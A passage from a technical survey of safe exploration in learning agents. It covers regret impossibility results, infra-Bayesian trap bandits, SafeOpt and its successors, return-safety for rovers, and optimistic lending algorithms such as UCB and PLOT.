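If the agent tries the uncertain action in round 100 and gets no reward, the chance that the action will ever produce one falls to 1 in 103. An agent that values next round's reward at 0.9 times this round's then never tries the action again. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to keep testing it. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when it judges the risk too high. They propose an agent that leaves its exploration to a mentor, a supervisor who can act in its place.

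### The Heaven or Hell problem

Some choices have no good strategy. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, describe the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which an agent has two untried actions. One has an unlimited positive reward and the other an unlimited negative one, and the agent can only guess which is which.

Adding a safe option does not remove the difficulty. Suppose that in each of *T* rounds an agent can wait and earn 0.5 units, or press one of two buttons. One button gives it 1 unit in every remaining round, and the other gives it nothing ever again. An agent that knew the right button could earn *T* units. An agent that always waits earns *T*/2, and one that presses a random button in the first round earns *T* or nothing with equal chance, which also averages *T*/2. Waiting for a while before guessing gives the same average. Expected regret is therefore *T*/2 under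 every strategy, so it cannot be sublinear in the number of rounds.

Any useful guarantee therefore needs an extra assumption. Some researchers assume that the agent is given the safety rule in advance, and others assume that it has a mentor. A third group assumes a fallback action that meets the safety requirement by a known margin, along with a cap on how much harm one step can do. The agent can then explore with some known probability without breaking the requirement. Liaw and Plaut keep the safe fallback but replace the cap on harm with a slope bound, a maximum rate at which outcomes change as situations change.

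### Two impossibility theorems

In each round of Liaw and Plaut's model, the agent sees a description of a situation and either commits or abstains. Abstaining earns 0 and reveals nothing. Committing means following its existing policy, which works well in familiar situations. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative.

Let *d* be the distance between the current situation and the most familiar one. At *d* = 0, committing earns a positive reward. The reward can change by at most *L* per unit of distance.

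Liaw and Plaut first prove that exploring without regard to unfamiliarity can lead to infinite expected regret. Suppose committing at distance *d* earns 1 − *Ld*. An agent that commits in the first round, whatever it sees, incurs regret of at least *Ld* − 1 in that round, because it could have abstained and earned 0. Its expected regret is therefore at least *L* times the average distance, minus 1. If the average distance is infinite, so is the expected regret.

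The average distance can be infinite even when every possible distance is finite. Suppose *d* is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average, and there are infinitely many of them. The theorem depends on such extreme distributions. If the average distance is finite, the expected loss from one blind commitment is also finite, though it may still be enormous.

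Many standard learning algorithms begin by trying every option once, the behavior the theorem covers. Liaw and Plaut add that abstaining for a fixed number of rounds first, or committing only with some fixed probability, does not help; the agent has to take the distance into account.

Their other theorem shows that caution can fail too. Suppose there are *T* rounds, every situation lies at distance *T*, and a fair coin decides whether the agent is in a good world or a bad one. Committing always earns 1 in the good world but 1 − *Ld* in the bad world, which is 1 − *LT* at distance *T*. Both worlds respect the slope bound and give a reward of 1 in the most familiar situation.

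Until the agent first commits, it sees the same things in both worlds, so its chance of ever committing is the same in both. If it commits, there is a 50 percent chance that this is the bad world, where the first commitment causes a loss of *LT* − 1, for an expected regret of at least (*LT* − 1)/2. If it never commits, there is a 50 percent chance that it has missed 1 unit in each of *T* rounds, for an expected regret of *T*/2. Both quantities grow linearly with *T*, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

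The proof alone does not establish Liaw and Plaut's conclusion that the agent should always abstain in this setting. Over 100 rounds with *L* equal to 1, an agent that commits once and then acts on what it learns has an expected regret of 49.5, compared with 50 for an agent that always abstains. With *L* equal to 10, the first agent's expected regret rises to 499.5, while the second's remains 50. Abstaining is clearly better only when outcomes can worsen quickly with distance.

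### An algorithm that abstains far from the familiar

The second theorem relies on situations that get farther away as the number of rounds grows. If the distribution of situations stays fixed, sublinear regret is possible, and Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that achieves it when situations arrive independently.

The algorithm draws a boundary around the most familiar situation at a distance equal to the natural logarithm of *T*, which is about 9.2 for 10,000 rounds. Beyond the boundary, it assumes the worst and always abstains. It divides the inside into small cells and keeps an average of the rewards it has received in each. It commits in a cell unless that average would be negative even after a generous allowance for error. This rule favors committing when the agent is uncertain, because a mistake inside the boundary does limited harm.

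The algorithm never collects data outside the boundary, so it never gets the evidence that could relax its caution there. Regret is still sublinear because each refusal forgoes at most 1 unit and the boundary is farther out in longer runs, so the share of refused situations shrinks toward zero. That share can shrink slowly. If the chance that a situation lies beyond distance *d* is 1/*d*, the algorithm refuses about 11 percent of situations in a run of 10,000 rounds and about 7 percent in a run of a million.

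Learning inside the boundary is also slower when situations have many features. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes 8 times as many rounds when situations differ in one feature, and about 4,000 times as many when they differ in ten. The algorithm also needs to know the slope bound *L*. If *L* is larger than the algorithm's designers think, a mistake inside the boundary can be worse than they planned for.

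### Preparing for the worst in a trap bandit

Liaw and Plaut's boundary depends on distance, but an agent may be unable to measure how unfamiliar an action is. It can then choose the action whose worst plausible result is least bad. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and others developed, applies this rule when the agent has no good grounds for assigning probabilities to some possibilities. The agent keeps a set of these possibilities and picks the action with the highest expected reward under the least favorable one.

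*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple agent of this kind on a choice between two slot-machine arms. One arm paid 1 unit with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. In a safe world the arms had no other outcomes, but in a risky world the better-paying arm was also a trap that occasionally cost 1,000 units. The published regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1 percent chance of that loss on each pull of the trap arm.

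Ordinary Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no such probability and prepared for both kinds of world. These are the results for agents that always chose the arm that currently looked best:

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, correct prior | 4.0% | 9.6 |
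| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, correct prior | 1.5% | 0.4 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with the wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. The wrong prior was extreme, putting the chance of a risky world at 1 percent when the true figure was 99 percent. Thompson sampling, which adds exploration by acting on hypotheses drawn at random from the agent's current beliefs, hardly helped. With the wrong prior, it still led to a catastrophe in 64.5 percent of runs.

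When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent lost a lot through caution. Choosing the worse arm in a safe world loses 0.4 units per round on average, so the agent's median regret of 39.6 units corresponds to 99 wrong choices in 100 rounds. The Bayesian agent had a catastrophe in 1.5 percent of runs. If each of those runs had one catastrophe, at a loss of 1,000 units, the average loss from catastrophes would be 15 units per run, still much less than the infra-Bayesian agent lost through caution. If a catastrophe ended the agent's existence, comparing average losses would not be enough to judge which agent did better.

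The infra-Bayesian agent could not have learned that it was in a safe world without accepting a large expected loss. Only the higher-reward arm gives evidence about the trap, and each pull without a catastrophe gives very little. In a risky world, a pull of that arm yields on average 9.6 units less than the other arm, while in a safe world it yields 0.4 more. The higher-reward arm is worth choosing only if the odds of a risky world are below 1 to 24. An agent that started at even odds would need more than 300 pulls without a catastrophe to reach those odds, three times the length of a run.

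### Telling justified refusal from a lock

Refusing to test an action can be justified when only the action itself could show whether it is fatal. If another observation could show this and would be reasonable to make, but the decision-maker never makes it, the refusal only keeps the limit from being revised.

When no safe test exists, whether refusal is wise still depends on how likely the danger is. In the trap bandit, avoiding the higher-reward arm is sensible if 99 percent of worlds are risky but wasteful if only 1 percent are. The agent with the dogmatic prior also has no safe test, because hell looks exactly like an ordinary environment until the agent disobeys. Its refusal follows from its beliefs, but it assigns 99 percent probability to hell for no reason. Waiting for more data would not help, so a designer would have to change the prior.

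Even plentiful past evidence is sometimes no guide. In another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism resets each arm's chance of a reward before every round, to between 0.3 and 0.7 on one arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 on the other. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the arm with the higher minimum. It would not switch even if the other arm kept giving more rewards, because the mechanism could be making that arm look attractive only to lower its odds later.

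More often, the broader theory that predicts a feared outcome also predicts something harmless. A reader's comment on Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) recommends testing the harmless prediction with the cheapest and least dangerous experiment that would be informative. If the prediction comes true, the decision-maker should take the trap more seriously, and if it fails, less so. As a child, Cohen or one of his co-authors wondered whether jumping from a sufficient height would make him fly. Jumping off a chair could not refute the idea, which concerned only greater heights. But the physics of falling bodies bears on it, and anyone can test that physics by dropping things.

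This approach needs some regularity that connects the safe test to the feared act, such as the slope bound in Liaw and Plaut's model. No algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret across their good and bad worlds, yet the two worlds are easy to tell apart close to the familiar situation. With *L* equal to 1, committing at a distance of 0.5 earns 1 in the good world and 0.5 in the bad one, so the agent could learn which world it is in without losing anything in either. The theorem holds because every situation arrives at distance *T*, so the agent never gets the chance to run this test.

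If a situation at 0.5 arose, or someone could arrange one, an agent that abstained there would needlessly keep itself from learning more. But a reward of 1 at that distance would not make it safe to commit at distance *T*, because the reward might stay at 1 for a while and then start to fall. The agent could rule that out only with observations farther from familiar situations.

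## Widening a safe region step by step

An agent can often collect those farther observations gradually. It tests an action close to one it knows to be safe, uses the result to work out how much farther it can go, and repeats. The algorithms in this section start with a small boundary and move it outward as the data allow, whereas Liaw and Plaut's algorithm sets its boundary once, based on the length of the run.

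The best known of them is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015. Researchers have since used it or its variants to tune robot controllers, deep brain stimulation and a particle accelerator.

### How SafeOpt works

Suppose engineers want to tune the controller of a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, as in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015). They don't know how well a setting performs until they fly with it, and a setting that performs below some threshold could damage the aircraft. Their initial safe set is the one setting they know performs acceptably, if not well.

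SafeOpt describes the unknown performance with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of uncertainty for every setting, tested or not. The margin is small near tested settings and larger far from them. The engineers also supply a slope bound *L* and a threshold *h*. As Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, set out the algorithm, each round has five steps:

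1. Use the data so far to calculate a lower bound *ℓ*(*x*) and an upper bound *u*(*x*) on the performance of every setting *x*.
2. Add a new setting *x*′ to the safe set if some setting *x* already in it satisfies *ℓ*(*x*) − *L* × *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*, where *d* is the distance between the two.
3. Within the safe set, mark every setting that might be the best. These are the settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the set.
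4. Also mark every setting that might enlarge the set. A setting qualifies if it would certify at least one new setting should its performance turn out to equal its upper bound.
5. Test the marked setting with the widest gap between its bounds, and add the result to the data.

The certification rule in step 2 is pessimistic. It assumes that the known setting performs as badly as the data allow, and that performance then falls as fast as the slope bound permits between there and the new setting. Step 4 is optimistic only in choosing which test to run, so an overly optimistic guess can waste a flight but cannot send the aircraft outside the safe set.

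Step 4 also keeps the search from settling too early. If the algorithm only tested settings that might be the best, it could skip a mediocre one at the edge of the safe set whose result would show that better settings beyond it are safe. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) describes StageOpt, a variant that first enlarges the safe set and only then looks for the best setting inside it.

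If the assumptions hold, then with a probability that the user chooses, such as 99 percent, SafeOpt never tests an unsafe setting and eventually comes as close as desired to the best setting it can reach safely from its starting point. Better safe settings may lie beyond a range of settings that the rule can never certify as safe, and SafeOpt will not find them however long it runs.

### How a slope bound can lock the region

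A simple example shows how much depends on *L*. Suppose settings lie along a line at intervals of 0.2, the threshold is 0, and the known safe setting, at position 0, has a value of 1. The true slope never exceeds 0.5, but the engineers don't know that and have to assume a maximum.

If they assume a slope of 6, SafeOpt can certify settings within 1/6, or about 0.167 units, of the known one. The nearest other setting is 0.2 units away, so SafeOpt can only test the known setting again. Repeating the test makes the estimate of its value more precise, but the value itself stays at 1, so the certified distance never exceeds 1/6. SafeOpt would never test a neighboring setting, even if its value were 1.1.

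If they assume a slope of 2, the known setting certifies 0.5 units, which includes the settings at 0.2 and 0.4. Suppose the value actually falls by 0.5 per unit in this direction and measurements are exact. The setting at 0.4 then has a value of 0.8 and certifies another 0.4 units, up to 0.8. Later tests extend the region to 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. At 1.4 the value is 0.3, which certifies only 0.15 units, so SafeOpt never tests the settings at 1.6 and 1.8, although they are safe too. In a direction where the value rises, each test would certify a longer distance than the one before.

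Assuming a slope of 0.3 immediately certifies settings up to 3.33 units from the known one as safe. But the value may reach zero at 2 and fall to −0.6 at 3.2, the last certified setting. SafeOpt gives priority to the settings with the most uncertain values, which tend to be far from the data, so it could test an unsafe setting early on.

Data can show that the assumed slope of 0.3 is too low. A test at 1.0 might give a value of 0.5, but a slope of at most 0.3 would keep the value there at 0.7 or above. No result could contradict the assumed slope of 6, because a function that never changes faster than 0.5 per unit also never changes faster than 6. Gentle slopes between tested settings would suggest that 6 is too high, but with that bound SafeOpt never tests a second setting. In any case, SafeOpt has no step for revising *L*.

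With settings 0.2 apart, any assumed slope above 5 stops the search at its starting point. Smaller steps can prevent this. If the engineers could try settings 0.1 apart, the safe region would grow to 0.9 in the direction where the value falls, even with an assumed slope of 6. The small lender could similarly risk a smaller loan, but this remedy works only where a smaller test is possible.

### Safety failures and stuck searches in simulation

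The lower bound *ℓ*(*x*) also depends on assuming an upper limit on the unknown function's RKHS norm (its norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space), which is roughly larger for functions that rise and fall more sharply. SafeOpt gets its bounds by adding and subtracting a multiple, *β*, of the Gaussian process's margin of uncertainty, and *β* has to include this limit for the safety guarantee to hold.

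Suppose the model's margin of uncertainty at the known setting is 0.05. With *β* at 2, the lower bound is 0.9, and settings up to 0.45 units away can be certified, assuming a slope of 2. With *β* at 10, the lower bound is 0.5, and the distance shrinks to 0.25 units. With *β* at 20, the lower bound is 0, and no other setting can be certified from this one. Repeated measurements would narrow the margin again, but each may be expensive, and the budget can run out before the margin is narrow enough.

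Fiedler and colleagues argue that nobody currently knows how to derive a numerical limit on the norm from realistic knowledge of a machine or a patient. Earlier implementations avoided the problem by fixing *β* at 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee. Choosing a very high limit to be careful can lead to the algorithm "getting stuck", unable to explore further. Users also have little basis for judging what counts as very high.

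To measure both kinds of error, they generated 100 random functions with a true norm of 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on every function, with 20 measurements per run. In the table, final performance is 0 if the best setting found was exactly at the safety threshold and 100 if it was the function's true maximum.

| How the algorithm set its bounds | Runs "not started" | Runs with a safety violation, average | Same, for the worst function | Final performance |
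|---|---|---|---|---|
| *β* fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8 |
| Norm limit of 2.5, too low | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8 |
| Norm limit of 10, correct | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5 |
| Norm limit of 20, too high | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7 |
| LoSBO, without a norm limit | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9 |

"Not started" presumably means that the algorithm never certified anything beyond its starting point. This happened in 30 percent of runs even with the correct limit, and doubling the limit more than doubled the share. Limits that were too low let nearly every run start, but they caused violations, which were concentrated in certain functions. The average violation rate was 4 percent, but on the worst function 2,862 of the 10,000 runs broke the safety rule, so an engineer whose machine resembles that function would face a much higher risk than the average.

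LoSBO, the algorithm in the last row, is Fiedler and colleagues' own proposal. It certifies new settings without using the Gaussian process. It takes a measured value *y*, subtracts the largest possible measurement error *E*, and applies the slope bound, so the rule becomes *y* − *E* − *L* × *d* ≥ *h*. If *E* and *L* are correct, every test is certain to be safe, not just highly likely to be. The Gaussian process still chooses which certified setting to test, so a poor model can waste tests but cannot cause a violation. LoSBO is not guaranteed to explore well, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it explores poorly in some unusual cases, though they saw none in their experiments.

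Fiedler and colleagues gave LoSBO a nearly ideal slope bound in their experiments. They calculated the steepest slope of each function directly and added 10 percent, which would be impossible if the function were unknown. With an assumed slope of 6 in the earlier example, LoSBO would lock just as SafeOpt does. Every run also began in the same continuous safe region as the function's highest point, so no algorithm had to cross an unsafe gap to reach it.

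### Estimating the bound from data

Estimating a slope bound from measurements would avoid having to guess it, but Fiedler and colleagues argue that the standard estimation methods do not suit strict safety requirements, because the measurements those methods need must already be safe.

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) estimates the norm while the search is running. A neural network trained on artificial functions with known norms predicts the real function's norm from the data so far. To check the prediction, the method generates many random functions that pass through the measured points, allowing for noise, and behave differently elsewhere. The estimate must be at least the average norm of these functions plus a statistical margin. It is then a valid upper limit with high probability, under the new assumption that the average norm of all such random functions is at least as large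 as the real function's norm.

PACSBO also makes separate estimates for the area the tests have covered, a somewhat larger area around it, and the whole range of settings. A function may be smooth where the machine works well and erratic where it becomes unstable. A single limit for the whole range would have to account for the erratic part, which would make the search overcautious in the smooth part.

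The later *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest norms among the random functions instead of their average. It assumes that the real function's norm is a random draw from the same distribution as theirs. If so, the real norm is unlikely to exceed nearly all the others. By the paper's formula, with 64 random functions, the algorithm can discard the largest norm, use the second largest as the limit, and have 99 percent confidence that this limit holds with at least 90 percent probability. As measurements accumulate, the random functions can differ less from the real one, and the limit becomes tighter.

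This reduces the risk of a lock, since tests inside the safe set can relax a limit that was too strict. But the data still come only from inside the set. A function that drops sharply just beyond the last certified setting can produce the same measurements as a smooth one, and its norm may be far larger than those of the random functions. Both methods worked on a real pendulum, which is evidence that their assumptions can be reasonable for such a machine. A user with a different machine would have to judge whether its behavior was typical of the random functions, which may be no easier than guessing the norm.

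### Crossing a gap between safe regions

Even with perfect bounds, SafeOpt stays in the region connected to its starting point. Suppose settings from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3 are safe but those in between are not. A search that starts at 0.5 can never certify a setting in the second region, because every chain of small steps has to pass through the unsafe settings.

Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, cross such gaps by making tests interruptible. SafeOpt treats a test as a single event with a good or bad outcome, but a robot usually takes some time to fail, and an observer can see the failure coming. GoSafe therefore learns two things: which controller settings are safe, and from which physical states, such as positions and speeds, a safe setting can still recover. It proceeds in three stages:

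1. Run SafeOpt from the usual starting state until there is nothing left to gain.
2. Start the robot from other states, to learn where known settings can serve as backups.
3. Try settings from anywhere in the range, including uncertified ones. If the robot reaches the edge of the states from which a backup is known to work, switch to the backup.

When the third stage finds a new safe region, the algorithm returns to the first two stages to explore it. An interrupted test shows only that the robot left familiar states, not that the setting would have failed. GoSafe therefore keeps a list of interrupted settings and can retry one if the area of recoverable states later grows past the point where the test stopped. This makes its refusals provisional, unlike the lender's rejection of job-changers.

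Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole on the end of a motor-driven arm that has to keep turning to hold the pole upright. The algorithm tuned two numbers in the controller, spending 20 trials on the first stage and 100 on the second. In the third, it interrupted most trials early but found a second safe region, which contained a slightly better controller than any in the first. The pole never fell. For comparison, they ran a standard algorithm that discourages failures without prohibiting them. It found a similar controller after 28 trials and 10 failures in one run, and after 18 trials and 7 failures in another. Avoiding those failures took more than 100 extra trials on this pendulum, but a more fragile robot might not have survived the faster method.

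The approach works only if the robot can be stopped in time. Its state has to be monitored often enough, and it has to pass through recoverable states before it fails. A lender, by contrast, has no backup policy to switch to once it has paid out a loan.

GoSafe can also lock when the best controller briefly swings the pole through states from which no known backup can recover, even though that controller would have brought it back. The algorithm then interrupts the controller on every attempt and never records a success. Baumann and colleagues' proof that GoSafe finds the best setting therefore assumes that the best setting's path stays inside the area GoSafe can learn is safe. The guarantee did not cover their pendulum test, because the test fixed *β* at 3, one of the shortcuts that Fiedler and colleagues criticize.

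Missing part of the safe region does not always matter. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) considers a controller that already has a preferred action in every state. A limit only has to exclude the dangerous actions this controller would choose, and to allow the best safe replacements. In simulations of a simple hovering craft, the learned limit left out 43 percent of the safe combinations of state and action, but the resulting actions differed from the best safe ones by an average of only 2 percent of the available range. Learning the limit took four simulated crashes, so the method suits cases where a few failures are tolerable. When random actions replaced the preferred ones, nearly the whole safe region mattered, because the next choice could fall anywhere in it.

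### Keeping a way back

An action that causes no damage can still leave an explorer stuck. A planetary rover may drive safely down into a crater and then be unable to climb out. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore define safety by the ability to return. A plan is safe at level *δ* if the explorer could get home with probability at least *δ* whenever it is recalled.

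The explorer must also know how to return. Even if a route back exists, the trip is not safe if that route goes through one of two passages and the explorer cannot tell which one is open.

They illustrate this with small grid worlds in which every square has a height from 1 to 5. The explorer can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of adjacent squares. An ordinary curious explorer, based on a standard algorithm called R-MAX, goes wherever it expects to uncover the most unknown squares. In one world, its third move takes it to a place it cannot leave, and the rest of the map remains unseen. In the same world, the safe explorer at first rejects a diagonal move because it knows of no way back. It explores elsewhere, finds a return route and then makes the move. Its caution did not block the move permanently because the missing evidence was available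 from another position.

In another world, moving east has a 20 percent chance of being irreversible, because one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block the return. At level 1.0 the explorer does not move east, although most of what it could learn lies in that direction. At a lower level it does. Moldovan and Abbeel's method estimates the risk of this move at twice its real value, so a user would have to tolerate an estimated risk of 40 percent to permit a real risk of 20 percent.

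The overstatement results from limited computing power. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any plan meets a given safety level is, in general, too hard for any known efficient algorithm. Their method instead checks a stricter condition that a computer can handle, so it rejects some plans that meet the level.

They also simulated a rover on a real area of Mars, two kilometers by one, for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. These were the results, measured as the reduction in entropy, or total uncertainty about the terrain's heights:

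| Required chance of being able to return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no requirement soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. Among the others, those permitted more risk learned more, and the rover at 70 percent learned almost five times as much as the one at 98 percent. At 100 percent the rover could not explore at all, but permitting a 2 percent risk was enough to let it explore. Moldovan and Abbeel explain that physical systems nearly always have a tiny chance of breaking through an unlucky sequence of events, so a demand for certainty can rule out every plan. Whether a 30 percent risk would be acceptable depends on what the rover costs and whether there is another one, which the simulation did not consider.

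### Larger problems and cheaper computation

SafeOpt compares all the settings on a grid, which limits it to small problems. With 100 values for each parameter, three parameters give a million settings and six give a trillion. Fiedler and colleagues consider algorithms of this type impractical beyond about three parameters. A neural network that controls a robot from camera images may have millions of parameters.

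*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to such problems by learning a model of how the system responds to actions. Many versions of the model may fit the data. A policy counts as safe only if its expected harm, such as the number of collisions, stays within the limit even under the least favorable version. In its first phase, ActSafe picks the safe policy that leads to the situations where the model is least certain. The new data rule out some versions, which lets more policies qualify as safe. In the second phase, it looks for the highest reward. As and colleagues prove that, under assumptions similar to SafeOpt's, every policy ActSafe tries meets the limit with high probability, and that it comes close to the best policy it can reach from its starting policies.

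With Gaussian process models, ActSafe learned to swing up a simulated pendulum and a pole on a cart without incurring any safety cost. A version that ignored the model's uncertainty did incur safety costs but ended with a higher reward. On camera-based tasks that gave a reward only for reaching a goal, ActSafe did much better than a version that pursued reward from the start, because that version's objective did little to steer it toward places where it could have learned more.

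Results on the camera-based tasks are weaker evidence for safety. A neural network with random initial weights cannot identify safe actions, so As and colleagues first let each agent collect 200,000 steps of data with no penalty for unsafe behavior. They suggest that a real system could do this under supervision. The initial safe set, which SafeOpt takes as given, therefore came from unrestricted trial and error. Afterward, ActSafe broke the limit much less often than the methods they compared it with, but still broke it sometimes.

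Gaussian processes are also slow to update. The time for a standard update grows with the cube of the number of observations, so doubling the data makes it take about eight times as long. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with a local average. Their algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, keeps running totals of the measurements made near each cell of a map. A new measurement changes only the totals of nearby cells, so the update time doesn't depend on how much data the algorithm already has.

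Murali and colleagues tested the method on Martian terrain, counting slopes steeper than 29 degrees as unsafe. It finished exploring in 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 seconds for an earlier method based on Gaussian processes. It never entered an unsafe cell, while the earlier method did so once. They also report that it certified nearly three times as many safe cells, but that comparison is doubtful because their count of 1,979 is higher than the 1,600 cells in the 40-by-40 grid they describe.

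The faster method is more cautious for the same amount of data and needs more steps to explore. It still requires a slope bound in advance. The bound restricts when safety can be extended from one cell to the next, and it now also widens the margin of error around each local average, since nearby cells may differ from the one in question. More data cannot remove that part of the margin. With the values Murali and colleagues used, a cell with an estimated slope of more than about 21.5 degrees could never help certify a neighbor, although the limit was 29 degrees.

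## Extrapolating optimistically on purpose

The algorithms in the previous section try something new only after a pessimistic calculation shows that it is safe, so one overly strict assumption can keep them from exploring at all. A learner that uses optimism under uncertainty instead assumes that an uncertain option is as good as the data still allow, and tries it if it looks worthwhile on that assumption.

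Extrapolating optimistically produces the evidence that precautionary limits block. An optimistic lender errs mainly by accepting applicants it should have rejected, and it can correct these errors after seeing the borrowers default. It gets no such evidence about applicants it wrongly rejects. Optimism also counters the hot stove effect by leading the learner to test options it may be underestimating.

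### Upper confidence bounds

The standard method gives each option a score called an upper confidence bound. This is the option's average result so far plus a margin that shrinks as data accumulate:

score = average + √(2 ln(1/*δ*)/*n*).

Here *n* is the number of times the learner has tried the option, and *δ* is the accepted probability that the true average is higher than the score.

Suppose a lender has made four loans to job-changers and only one borrower repaid. The average return is −0.5 units, so a lender that followed its estimates would stop lending to them. With *δ* at 0.05, the margin is 1.22, and adding it to the average gives a score of 0.72. Refusing earns 0, so the optimistic lender makes another loan.

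If job-changers repay with probability 0.4, their average return settles near −0.2, and the score drops below zero after about 150 loans. The lender then stops lending to them, having lost about 30 units. If they repay with probability 0.6, the score will probably stay above zero and the lender will keep making a profit.

Bad luck can still permanently end lending to a good group, because a single score below zero stops the loans. The 5 percent risk of this applies each time the lender checks the score. To keep the total risk under 5 percent across ten thousand checks, the lender could set *δ* to 0.000005. It would then make about 610 loans to a bad group, and lose about 122 units, before stopping.

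Optimism keeps total regret low only if the lender's estimates become accurate, as Pacchiano and colleagues explain in their work on the bank loan problem. A lender that never underestimates an applicant never refuses a good one, so all its regret comes from bad loans. The expected loss on each bad loan is at most the amount by which the lender overestimated its return, so losses stay small once the estimates are accurate. A lender that assumed everyone would repay, whatever the data, would keep losing money on bad loans indefinitely.

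### Pseudo-label optimism

The margin has a formula for a simple average but is much harder to calculate for a neural network. An earlier method, NeuralUCB, adds a bonus based on the network's internal representation of each applicant. Pacchiano and colleagues warn that a network trained on past acceptances may no longer reflect uncertainty about some features, and that a bonus added afterwards cannot restore it.

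Their own method, Pseudo-Label Optimism (PLOT), does without an explicit margin. It tests whether the existing data would overrule a favorable guess about the new applicant:

1. Accept everyone in the first batch of applicants.
2. For each later batch, train an ordinary model on the borrowers whose outcomes are known.
3. Take the applicants this model would reject, and pick some or all of them at random for reconsideration.
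4. Add them to the data temporarily, labeled as if they had repaid, and retrain a copy of the model.
5. Accept the applicants who, according to the retrained model, will probably repay.
6. Discard the invented labels and record the real outcomes of the loans.

The invented label can change the prediction if the lender has seen few similar applicants, but not if many similar borrowers have defaulted, because their records outweigh it.

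A weight *W* sets how strongly the invented label counts. Suppose the model estimates only one repayment rate for all job-changers, and PLOT reconsiders each of them separately. After retraining, the estimated rate is

(repayments + *W*)/(loans + *W*).

This is at least one half as long as defaults exceed repayments by no more than *W*. The lender therefore refuses the group once defaults are ahead by *W* + 1, which is also the number of units it has lost by then. A group that repays 60 percent of the time reaches that point with probability (0.4/0.6) to the power *W* + 1:

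| Weight | Chance of permanently refusing a group that repays 60% of the time | Loss before refusing a group that repays 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no optimism) | 67% | 1 unit |
| 1 | 44% | 2 units |
| 10 | 1.2% | 11 units |

In this simple model, a fixed weight always leaves some chance of a lock. A weight that grows over time can reopen a mistaken refusal, because it eventually exceeds the lead defaults had built up. A single rate may overstate or understate how strongly a real network responds to the invented label.

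The other parameter is a radius. When PLOT retrains the model, it uses only past borrowers whose features lie within this distance of the new applicant's. A small radius keeps dissimilar borrowers from outweighing the invented label, but it also leaves less evidence to correct that label if it is wrong.

### The guarantee and the benchmarks

Pacchiano and colleagues prove that PLOT's regret grows only logarithmically under several assumptions. Applicants must come independently from a fixed population. The model must be able to represent the true odds of repayment, and the logarithm of those odds must have a slope of at most *L*. That logarithm must also be at least *τ* away from zero for every applicant, so that nobody is a borderline case. PLOT must reconsider every rejected applicant, one at a time.

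The settings in the theorem are extreme. If the applicants closest to even odds repay 40 or 60 percent of the time, *τ* is about 0.4. With *L* equal to 1, the radius is about 0.0013, so hardly any past borrower would count as similar. The main term in the formula for the weight is about 570 after a thousand applicants, at 95 percent confidence. The formula also seems to contain a misprint. It uses the larger of two terms, and one of them is always big enough to get the applicant accepted, whatever the record of similar borrowers. Using the smaller term would make more sense.

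The experiments used a weight of 1 and an unlimited radius, so the theorem does not cover them. Pacchiano and colleagues turned three public datasets into lending problems with one-sided feedback. The good cases were people earning more than $50,000 a year in the first dataset, bank customers on whom a marketing campaign had worked in the second, and images of the handwritten digit 5 in the third. Each run had 2,000 batches of 32 cases.

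They compared PLOT with NeuralUCB, with a greedy learner that always followed its current estimates, and with an epsilon-greedy learner that also accepted some cases at random. PLOT's regret was about as low as the others' on the first two datasets and lower on the digits. Its regret also varied less between runs than NeuralUCB's or the greedy learner's. When PLOT reconsidered a rejected case, it was three to five times as likely to accept a good one as a bad one, so it wasn't just accepting at random. But these results are averages of only five runs, and none of the datasets contained loan data.

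### Choosing whom to reconsider

Applying PLOT to every rejected applicant greatly increases false acceptances, especially early on. In practice, Pacchiano and colleagues limited these errors by reconsidering only a small random share of rejected applicants. In *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret*, Gal, Singh and colleagues (2023) propose choosing that share more carefully with AdOpt, a method that adds a filter before the retraining step.

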